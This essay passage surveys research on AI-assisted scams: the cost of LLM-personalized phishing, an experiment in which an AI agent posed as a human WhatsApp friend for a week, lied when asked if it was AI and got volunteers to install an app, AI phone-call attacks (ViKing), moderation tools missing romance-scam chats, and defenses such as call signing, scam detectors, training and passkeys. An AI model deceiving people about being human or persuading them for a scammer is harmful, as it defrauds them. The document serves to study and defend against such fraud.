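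In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more convincing an email becomes with each added detail about its recipient. They had 180 working Americans rate emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The simplest version mentioned only the workplace. The next added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the last a coworker and a shared project. Each step made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28 percent the odds that people said they would click, so those odds roughly doubled over all three steps.

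The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work. They said that details that fit their routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details, or a request that would normally come some other way, made them suspicious.

This may help explain why, in Braunschweig, people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalized email, at 6.3 percent compared with more than 12 percent for everyone else. The small models tended to stray from the specific facts and write something vaguer when given a lot of material. People with a large online presence may also get more unsolicited invitations and be warier of them. Better models could stick to the facts, but they wouldn't make people less wary. A few accurate facts are enough, so removing personal information from the web would provide little protection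 unless nearly all of it were removed.

### Three cents per email

Czybik and colleagues estimated that personalizing 4,010 emails with an LLM cost about $120, or just under 3 cents each. That is very cheap for spear phishing but expensive for spam, at about 340 times the rate of $88 per million messages that the bulk mailer charged in 2002. Seven minutes of a person's time costs 64 cents at the average Russian wage and about $4 at the average American wage, based on the hourly rates in Heiding and colleagues' economic analysis.

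Besides these costs, the break-even condition depends on how many clicks lead to a loss. Victims who click a link usually lose nothing until they also enter a password or make a payment, and the attacker must then turn the password into money. Bethany and colleagues cite an earlier study in which at least 7.42 percent of visitors to phishing sites gave up credentials and later had fraudulent transactions. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure, so they borrowed rates from ordinary online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of visitors buy something. They assumed that each victim yields $136.

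The table uses that payoff and the click rates from Braunschweig, and assumes that every email arrives.

| Email | Cost per email | Share of recipients who click | Clicks that must lead to a payoff to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, at the 2002 bulk price | $0.000088 | 4% | 1 in 62,000 |
| Personalized by LLMs | $0.03 | 10% | 1 in 450 |
| Personalized by a person, Russian wage | $0.64 | 24% | 1 in 52 |
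| Personalized by a person, American wage | $4.03 | 24% | 1 in 8 |

At the lowest marketing conversion rate, one click in 167 makes the scammer money. LLM-personalized phishing would be profitable at that rate, but the same work done by a person would lose money even at the Russian wage. The expense of human labor used to protect people with ordinary bank balances from spear phishing.

Bulk mail is still the cheapest way to get a click, at about a fifth of a cent compared with 30 cents for LLM-personalized mail. A spammer with unlimited addresses and a way past the filters has little reason to pay for personalization. Personalization makes more sense when the number of targets is limited, as in an attack on one company, or when filters would catch thousands of identical messages. The Braunschweig experiment couldn't measure how many emails would normally arrive, because the university had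 set its spam filter to let them through. But when the researchers tested the filter on their emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large audiences. They acknowledge leaving out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. If that step takes an hour of a person's time per victim, it affects profit much more than whether the email cost 3 cents or 64.

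### Conversations that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks becoming someone's friend or partner and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal organizations run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them former low-level workers, and examines how much of the work an LLM could do.

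In a scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found targets and built trust with them. They worked from scripts and communicated almost entirely by text. In line with Herley's logic, they had to find out a target's job, family situation and investment experience in the first few conversations, and they dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the conversation to a senior colleague, who got the money.

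Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could do the trust-building. They asked volunteers to spend a week chatting on WhatsApp with two strangers, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person trained in scammers' methods. To seem human, the agent waited before answering, split its messages, made typos and went offline at night.

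On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the study, ten (46 percent) installed it for the AI and four (18 percent) for the person. Volunteers reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. When the AI forgot someone's name, volunteers accepted an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One volunteer asked whether it was using AI to reply, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects.

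The comparison with human scammers is weak. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Because the volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, the experiment couldn't measure how many real targets would lose interest on the first day.

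Even so, an obsolete model kept up a false identity for a week with people who talked to it every day. Software that screens for harmful content is unlikely to detect such a conversation. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues, without the final request for money, and ran them through three moderation tools. One of the tools, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 percent of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting dialogues, because these contained only friendly conversation.

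### Does cheap persuasion change the outcome?

In one example from Herley's model, a scammer finds it worthwhile to pursue 34 percent of potential victims when one scam works on all of them. If they fall into 20 equal groups that each require a different scam, the share drops to about 2 percent. The variety of people's weaknesses therefore helped protect them. It protects them much less if an LLM can cheaply work out a different approach for each person, and Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that LLMs make many small, tailored attacks profitable.

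Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue that writing the messages was never the bottleneck for scammers and that the effective defenses target later stages of the scam. Herley's paper supports their argument with the observation that criminals can steal passwords by the million but need to recruit people to help them empty the bank accounts.

Kapoor and Narayanan's side has the better argument on business email compromise (BEC). The average reported loss is about $123,000, so it was always worth an attacker's time to spend an hour on an email, and the June 2026 campaign against 67,000 people apparently needed only a simple script. LLMs had also written a much smaller share of the BEC messages that Barracuda caught than of the spam it caught.

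In romance-baiting, by contrast, most of the staff worked on conversations with victims. In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their English, write in languages they didn't speak, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described trials in which one worker used an LLM to handle several victims at once, and nobody reported that an LLM did all the trust-building. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

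Criminals had already lowered the cost of talking to victims by forcing people to do it, which complicates the idea that expensive labor protected the public. An LLM saves these criminals less money than it would save an employer who pays wages, but it doesn't require a guarded building that police can raid. The price of using a model will probably soon stop being an obstacle.

National statistics don't settle the dispute. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reports that scammers took $16.6 billion in 2024 through basic email and impersonation schemes, but that figure appears to be the FBI's total for all kinds of internet crime. That total rose again in 2025, while phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2023 (according to Heiding and colleagues) to fewer than 200,000 in 2025. If easier writing had simply multiplied successful phishing, complaints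 should have risen, though people don't report emails they never recognize as phishing.

A reader of *human study on ai spear phishing campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues' summary of their own experiment, asked why scammers weren't already making full use of the method. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". That may be right, but the same reply could be given if something other than time were holding scammers back. The slow adoption in the compounds is more informative, because their managers employ AI specialists and have a strong incentive to cut costs.

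The managers also have a reason to keep people for the last step, the request for money. Every insider said that senior staff handle it, since a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. In the division of 300, at most 39 people did this, a count that also includes the managers, money launderers and technicians. If LLMs brought in ten times as many trusting victims, these few people couldn't deal with them all. They would probably handle the richest victims themselves and use an LLM for the rest, who previously had not been worth a scammer's time.

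## Phone calls and encrypted messages

Gmail's filter worked because Google could read every message, compare it with millions of others and score the sender. A phone company, by contrast, knows which number is calling which, but not what the caller will say once someone answers. WhatsApp and other services with end-to-end encryption can't read the messages they deliver, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can.

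### Why encryption weakens filtering

Hearn wrote his 2014 account of Gmail's filter partly to address how encryption would affect spam filtering. He expected filtering to get much worse if providers could no longer read the mail.

A reputation system needs data on legitimate mail as well as spam to correct its mistakes about a sender. Users' apps could decrypt each message and report to a central server whether it was good or bad. But a useful report would have to include details such as the sender and the links, and every detail that made the filter more accurate would also reveal more to the server about whom people write to and what they send each other.

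A server that can't read mail also can't tell whether reports about it are true. A spammer who wants to fool Gmail has to send real messages to real accounts, which takes resources. When the server can't check, a spammer can report messages that never existed as good, and a business can report a competitor's mail as spam.

Google also kept secret most of the features it scored. If the scoring moved to people's phones, spammers could take the app apart and see what they had to change. Hearn considered hardware that runs a secret program and proves to the server what it ran. That might prevent false reports, but users would have to trust the secret program with their messages, and if they were willing to do that, they could just use Gmail.

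Yet WhatsApp didn't seem to have much spam. Hearn thought this was because one company controls the whole service, whereas anyone can set up a mail server. WhatsApp can restrict sign-ups, close accounts and change the app without reading messages. An operator can also count how many strangers an account messages, if the encryption hides only the content.

This control is a structural advantage, but it works best against accounts that behave in obviously unusual ways. An AI agent that chats with a few people per account for weeks, as in the romance-baiting experiment, looks much like an ordinary user from the outside. The service operator then depends on victims to report the account, and victims of a convincing scam report it late.

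### How phone companies sign calls

Caller ID used to have the same weakness as the From line of an email. The caller's side supplied the number, and the companies that passed the call along had no reliable way to check it. Some callers had good reasons to control what number appeared. A doctor calling patients from a personal phone may want to show the office's number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its own. When internet calling made it cheap to call from anywhere in the world, scammers could use the same freedom to show the number of a bank, a government agency or a neighbor.

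The phone industry's solution is called STIR/SHAKEN, and it resembles DKIM, the signature system for email:

1. The caller's phone company creates a short record with the caller's number, its own name and an "attestation level", which states how much it knows about the caller.
2. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the matching public key. It can then use the attestation level to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

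There are three levels. The last column of the table comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use the firm's software.

| Attestation level | What the signing company claims | Robocalls as a share of calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | 1.6% |
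| B (partial) | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

Robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, made up 3.2 percent of all calls, signed or not. A call with an A-level signature is therefore half as likely to be a robocall as the average call. That helps a filter that combines many signals, but it's far from proof that the call is legitimate. Only 54.8 percent of calls arrived with any signature, although this was the highest share TransNexus had recorded. Many calls lack one partly because signing works only on internet-based phone networks, and many smaller companies still use older equipment.

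### Robocalls and fraud since the mandate

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, required the large ones to sign calls by June 30, 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), supporters credit call signing with an 11 percent drop in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022.

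The number of robocalls has since risen and fallen without a clear trend. The FCC (2024) cited a decline of nearly 10 percent in the first half of 2024, to about 4.1 billion calls in June. *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (Linask, 2025) reported a rise of nearly 12 percent in the first four months of 2025. In April 2026 Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls, or about 13 each. These totals include legal calls, such as appointment reminders, so they are a poor measure of fraud.

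Forged caller ID numbers probably became less common. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) shows that complaints about deceptive caller ID fell 49 percent, from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about calls to people on the Do Not Call list fell only 25 percent over the same period, so a general decline in complaints doesn't explain the whole drop.

Scammers could also send texts, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. In 2025 Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to impostors, who most often made contact by automated text. Nobody has shown that signing calls caused this shift, since texting was also becoming cheaper and more common. But protecting only one channel gives scammers a reason to use another.

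### Why a signed call can still be a scam

The Congressional Research Service points out that STIR/SHAKEN examines only a call's routing data, so it can't show whether the call is part of a scam or whether the speaker will be an AI. A scammer who rents a phone number under a real or stolen name can correctly receive an A. Scammers can also use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and send internet calls into the mobile network from those cards' genuine numbers. TNS, a company that analyzes phone traffic, lists SIM boxes among the reasons people trust A-level calls less.

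Many signatures also contain false information. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an estimate that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is false because it means that the caller has a right to use the number, which a B does not.

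With DKIM, a domain signs its own mail, and its reputation suffers if it sends spam. A phone company signs for customers who pay it by the call, so it has less reason to check them closely. But ZipDX, a company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that just 25 phone companies carried 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analyzed. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies from the register that other phone companies must check before accepting their calls. In May 2026 it proposed that phone companies vet every company they accept calls from and block calls that arrive unsigned. The blocking rule would also affect honest callers whose phone companies still use old equipment.

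The best-documented case of a cloned voice on the phone involved this failure. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, political consultant Steve Kramer sent voters robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls showed the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls with an A-level attestation, based only on its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. The signatures may have helped investigators by identifying the company that let the calls in, but they also made the calls look more trustworthy to voters.

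### AI agents that make the calls

Phone scams have a higher success rate than phishing emails but used to need a person on every call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could replace that person in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They built a system, ViKing, from commercial services. One turned the other person's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and another spoke it.

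The researchers had 240 paid participants play employees of a fictional company who had access to confidential information. ViKing then called them and tried to get the information, succeeding with 52 percent overall. The success rate was 77 percent among participants who had received no warning about such calls and 33 percent among those who had received the most explicit warning.

Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the participants had been warned. If the lowest cost belongs to the unwarned group and the highest to the most warned, both figures imply a cost of about 38 cents per call, roughly 13 times that of an LLM-personalized email in the Braunschweig experiment. If each victim yielded $136, as Heiding and colleagues assumed for phishing, a scammer would still break even with one success in about 350 calls.

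Real success rates are surely much lower than 52 percent. The participants had agreed to take a call, and the secrets they gave away were fictional, so they had nothing to lose. Many people don't answer unknown numbers. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison. But the models are two years old, and even among the most warned participants, the success rate was about 100 times what a scammer would need to break even.

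People can't reliably recognize an AI caller by ear. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam recordings to 22 listeners, who correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI voices for human and five of the eight human voices for AI, often with some confidence. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI recordings had these too.

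A score below 50 percent doesn't mean that people are systematically fooled, because the study had only 22 listeners and the human recordings came from two people reading a script with the "ums" written in, which may have sounded artificial. But the finding that people couldn't tell AI voices from human ones agrees with earlier research. Even telling them apart perfectly would be of limited use, because legitimate companies also use AI voices and human scammers still make calls.

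The voices in both experiments were generic. Cloning a particular person's voice requires a recording, but a short one is enough. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio produced an 85 percent match with the original speaker. A similarity score doesn't measure how often a clone would fool the speaker's family, who may notice unusual wording as well as an odd sound.

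US authorities treat AI calls as a current threat. The FBI's report on 2025 describes scammers who use cloned voices to request wire payments. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in May 2026 that technical defenses are only partly effective because scammers have adopted AI and internet calling. Neither source gives a reliable count of successful frauds with cloned voices.

### Calling back on a known number

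The simplest way to verify a caller without relying on their voice is to hang up and call back on a number obtained some other way, such as from a bank card or an old contract. The quality of the imitation then doesn't matter, just as it doesn't when a clerk phones a supplier on the number on file.

Such a call to the title company, using a number from the original paperwork, would probably have stopped the $1.3 million fraud in Missouri. The number must not come from the suspicious message, because scammers often provide one, as in the fake help line in Dell's order confirmations. A company also has to protect the phone numbers it keeps on file. If a clerk accepts a supplier's new phone number by email in March, calling that number in April doesn't verify new bank details.

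Calling back takes a few minutes and hardly ever harms an honest caller, so a false alarm matters much less here than when a filter deletes a legitimate message. The main weakness is that people have to make the call, and scammers try hard to stop them by claiming the matter is urgent or secret. A company can deal with this better than a family, because it can set its payment system to reject new bank details until a second employee has recorded that the call was made.

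### Limits on strangers

Phones and messaging services can also treat strangers differently without analyzing what they say. iPhone users can send texts from anyone outside their contacts to a separate folder. This filter relies on the recipient's contact list, which a scammer can't edit. It also hides the first text from a new doctor or a delivery driver, and it gives no protection when a scammer writes from a friend's hijacked account.

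US phone companies must also block calls and texts that appear to come from certain numbers, such as unassigned numbers and bank lines that only receive calls. This rule produces few false positives, because nobody should call from those numbers. But it doesn't apply to WhatsApp or iMessage.

An operator that can read messages has more options. *Microsoft Teams is getting a suite new AI features* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to have AI examine Teams chats from November 2026, mainly when an outsider contacts someone for the first time. This limits the loss of privacy to the riskiest conversations, but it won't catch a scammer who starts with friendly small talk and asks for money a month later, unless the AI keeps reading.

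### Detecting scams on the phone itself

A program on the recipient's phone can examine a call or an encrypted message without sending it to anyone. In 2014 Hearn thought that even old-fashioned spam filtering would drain a phone's battery too quickly. Phones can now run small language models, but it is unclear whether those models are good enough to detect social engineering.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 571 real Korean calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. Half of the examples were legitimate conversations in which a police officer summons someone. The best model, with 10.8 billion parameters, classified 98 percent of the examples correctly, compared with 90 percent for a version of GPT-4o without this training. A model with 1 billion parameters, a more realistic size for a phone, reached 91 percent, up from 55 percent before training.

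The paper gives false positives as a share of all examples, but only half of the examples were legitimate, so the best model raised a false alarm on about 2 percent of legitimate conversations and the smallest on about 12 percent. For someone who gets 100 honest calls for every scam call, that would mean about 2 false alarms per scam call with the best model and 12 with the smallest. Ordinary calls should cause fewer, since a chat with a friend sounds less like a call from a fake prosecutor than a real police summons does. But the models had learned only one kind of scam, and the results don't show how they would handle others.

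Detection on the phone also brings back two problems Hearn described. Scammers can buy the same phone and practice until the detector no longer flags them, and an AI agent could automate this practice. Each phone also has access only to its owner's conversations, so it can't detect that the same caller has just told 30 other people the same story.

### Do people heed the warnings?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether warnings make people more suspicious by having 98 people listen to a staged call from a fake prosecutor. One group got no warning, one got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and one got a prediction at every stage of what the caller would say next. The table shows average suspicion scores, where higher means more suspicious.

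| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

By the end, suspicion had faded among people who got no warning but stayed high among those who got either kind. The paper presents the running predictions as clearly better than a single warning, but the scores differ by only 0.27 and 0.10 points at the last two stages. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting any warning at the right moment. This helps designers, because one well-timed warning annoys people less than running predictions do.

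However, the participants knew in advance that the caller might be a scammer, and they had no money at stake. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which people went along with scam calls even though they said they were suspicious. Scammers can prepare victims for such warnings, for instance by showing them forged court documents to counter an alert that the prosecutor is fake. In the ViKing experiment, a third of the people who received the strongest warning still gave away the information.

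### AI helpers that follow a conversation

A more capable helper could work out why a deal is unsafe and tell the user what to check. In *Beyond Detection* (August 2026), Xu, Zafar and colleagues tested five language models in this role. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. The models read each conversation in up to five steps and chose at each step whether to let it continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop.

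The models also had to identify what was wrong. In a quarter of the scams, the contact lied about who they were or whom they worked for. In another quarter, the contact might be a real agent but had no connection to that home. The rest either lacked enough independent evidence or sent the renter's payment and documents through an unauthorized channel. Each case came in three versions, worded to sound suspicious, neutral or trustworthy.

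| Model | Scams in which it stepped in | Scams in which it also identified the problem | Honest cases in which it stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

None of the models told the renter to go ahead with a harmful request, so all five would have passed a test that checked only for bad advice. But Qwen never objected to anything, and Llama stepped in more often with honest contacts than with scammers. Llama also stepped in almost twice as often when a scam sounded suspicious as when the same scam was worded neutrally, and an attacker with an LLM can easily avoid a suspicious tone. Claude identified the problem equally often in all three versions. It missed 9 of the 240 scams and caught the rest before the contact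 asked for money or documents.

Even Claude had trouble with agents who had no connection to the home. It stepped in for 51 of these 60 scams but correctly identified the problem in only 16. A renter who gets the wrong explanation may check the wrong thing. For example, a renter who confirms that the agent really works for the company will be reassured and may pay.

The scammers in this test followed a fixed script and didn't respond to the helper. A real scammer could ask what the helper objected to and produce a document that answers the objection. A helper that also reads the scammer's messages is exposed to instructions hidden in them, as were the email assistants described earlier. Claude's false alarm rate rests on a single case out of 60, and the study had no human participants, so it couldn't measure how often people would ignore the advice.

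The best model also raises a privacy problem, because it runs on its maker's servers. A user who wants its help with an encrypted chat must send that company the messages, including those of the other person, who may not have agreed. The two models that ran on the researchers' own hardware did worst, but they were old, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that training could improve small models a lot, at least for one kind of scam. Until a phone can run a model as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6, users could limit the loss of privacy by asking for help only when a conversation turns to money, although by then they may already trust the scammer more than the model.

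## Training people to spot phishing, and logins that cannot be phished

A helper that follows a conversation can warn people about a scam, but they still decide how to respond. For about two decades, employers have tried to improve such decisions by teaching staff to recognize phishing. Another approach is to change the login so that even someone who believes the phishing message has no secret to give away.

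### Signs that LLMs remove

Courses teach people to look for signs of phishing, such as bad grammar and odd greetings. Some of these signs appeared only because attackers wrote badly or had little time, while others come from what the fraud has to achieve.

| Sign | Why phishing has it | With an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad grammar and spelling | Many attackers wrote poorly in the victim's language | Gone |
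| "Dear customer" and other generic text | Personalizing each message took labor | Mostly gone |
| The wrong tone for the workplace | Outsiders didn't know how colleagues wrote to each other | Fading, because an agent can copy the style of stolen mail |
| An unexpected request | The attacker needs the victim to do something unusual | Remains |
| A changed bank account | The money has to reach the attacker | Remains |
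| Pressure to act now | The attacker wants to finish before anyone checks | Remains, but easier to disguise |

Pressure is the least reliable of the last three. It doesn't have to appear in the first message, and romance-baiting scammers wait weeks before asking for money. It also looks normal in many offices. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 43 comments described urgency as convincing and 39 as suspicious. Comments on style were also split. But 123 of 161 comments about the requested action gave it as a reason for suspicion, as did 58 of 62 comments about the use of email instead of another channel.

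So people can find a request suspicious even when it is well written, at least when they know the emails are fake, as these participants did.

The US standards agency NIST rates phishing emails as harder to spot when they have fewer visible flaws and fit the recipient's work better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used this scale in a trial with 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Seven percent clicked on the easy emails and 15 percent on the hard ones. An LLM can turn an easy email into a hard one by correcting its flaws and adapting it to the recipient's job.

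### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023.

The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four, they saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and each format came in a generic version and a version about the email they had just fallen for. For five of the ten emails, the table shows the share of employees who clicked, averaging the four training groups.

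| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Over all ten emails, the training groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower. This small difference is unlikely to be chance, but the click rate depended far more on which email was sent. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital system also required an annual security course, and people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

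According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), about 15,000 malicious emails a month could get past the hospital system's filter even if it worked 99.9 percent of the time. If staff clicked on these as often as on the simulations, training would reduce clicks from about 2,060 to 1,810 a month, though a single click may be enough for an attacker.

The trial was a weaker test of whether people can learn to spot phishing, because only those who clicked saw any training, and more than half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fall for a later email than those who were offered one but didn't finish. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a page of tips was not linked to a lower risk.

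### Trials that found more, or less

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement among over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5 percent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter.

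However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails ranged from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36 percent of its recipients. A change in the mix of emails could therefore have caused much of the drop.

Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 percent of employees who failed once never failed again. Chance alone could explain this, so it doesn't necessarily show that they learned. On average, employees failed 5.1 percent of the emails, and each employee received at most ten. If everyone had a constant 5.1 percent chance of failing each of ten emails, 78 percent of those who failed at all would fail only once.

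Rozema and Davis did have an untrained group, whose members clicked on 9.8 percent of the emails, compared with 10.5 percent for people who had taken a mandatory course. But the group had only 462 members, so its click rate has a margin of error of almost three percentage points. The trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), reported that interactive training raised the reporting of phishing by 37 percent, based on about 4,000 people. In the full trial, 9.9 percent of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9 percent of those without training, a difference that could be due to chance.

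The content of the training page may matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 phishing simulations run at a large university from 2016 to 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and were then shown a training page, had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap probably reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that the click and the page together raised the risk of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

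Pages that urged people to report phishing, or explained how it exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, largely eliminated this effect. Pages that marked the telltale signs in the email made the effect slightly worse. This study also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether any of the pages were better than no training. The results suggest that pointing out flaws in one email does little to prepare people for the next.

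### The trainers' reply

The training industry disputes the negative results. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of the training company KnowBe4 argues that such studies are limited and don't test the training his company recommends, which includes lessons and simulations at least once a month. He says KnowBe4's customers reduce their click rates from over 30 percent to under 5 percent, and that fewer than 3 percent of them have had a data breach while they were customers.

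Grimes admits to a bias, and these figures don't come from a controlled comparison. A company can lower its click rate by sending test emails that are easier to spot, and companies that buy security training may also be better protected in other ways. UC San Diego Health did send simulations every month, though most staff saw training less often.

Grimes is more persuasive when he argues that filters will always miss something, so staff should know how to report what gets through. One report can protect everyone else who received the same email, much as Gmail users' spam reports do. Rozema and Davis found that for nine of 17 simulated emails that people had both clicked on and reported, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A security team would have to remove the email automatically or very quickly to use that time.

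Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting, so their trial doesn't contradict this argument. But reporting works best against mass mailings. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.6 percent of recipients reported the email. If employees report independently at that rate, an email to 100 of them will almost certainly be reported. An email to ten has a 64 percent chance of being reported, and an email to one has less than a 10 percent chance. An LLM agent that writes to one person at each company avoids most of this protection.

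Personalization may reduce reporting further. In Francia and colleagues' survey, 37 percent of participants who said they wouldn't click would have reported the least personalized emails, compared with 28 percent for the most personalized. More would have deleted those instead, which doesn't protect anyone else.

### How a passkey login works

A password is easy to phish because its owner can type it into the wrong website. Security keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer or communicate with it wirelessly, remove that possibility. So do passkeys, which use the same method but are usually stored on a phone or computer. The login works like this:

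1. When someone sets up a passkey for example.com, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It stores the private key together with the name of the site and sends the public key to the site.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser asks the device for a key that belongs to the site on the screen. It takes the site's address from the connection itself, so the page can't lie about it.
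4. The user approves the login, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN. The device then uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose an attacker builds a perfect copy of example.com at examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The victim doesn't notice and tries to log in. The attacker's server gets a genuine challenge from the real site and passes it on to the victim's browser. But the browser looks for a key for examp1e.com, which the device doesn't have. If the victim creates a new passkey for the fake site, that passkey's signatures won't work on the real site, which has a different public key on file.

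Improving the copy of the site doesn't help the attacker, because nobody has to judge how genuine it looks. An LLM can't talk the victim into reading out the private key, since the victim never sees it. This protection is built into the login, because the real site controls which key and address it accepts.

Ho and colleagues also recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct site. This protection is weaker, because a victim can still copy the password and paste it into the fake page.

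### Why one-time codes are weaker

Many sites text users a one-time code or have an app generate one. The code expires soon, but users can still be tricked into typing it into a fake site. When a victim enters a password there, the attacker's program immediately enters it on the real site. The real site texts the victim a code, the victim types it into the fake page, and the program submits it before it expires, which logs the attacker in.

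Google and New York University measured how often this kind of attack succeeded in 2018. When a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new device, Google asks for extra proof of identity. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined over 350,000 hijacking attempts that had triggered such a check. The table shows the share that each check stopped.

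| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of 2 |
| Tapping "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

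Even weak checks stopped the bots. Phishers could get past questions about the phone number or location by asking the victim the same questions. The prompt on a phone probably did better than a texted code because it showed where the login came from, so some victims noticed that the login wasn't theirs.

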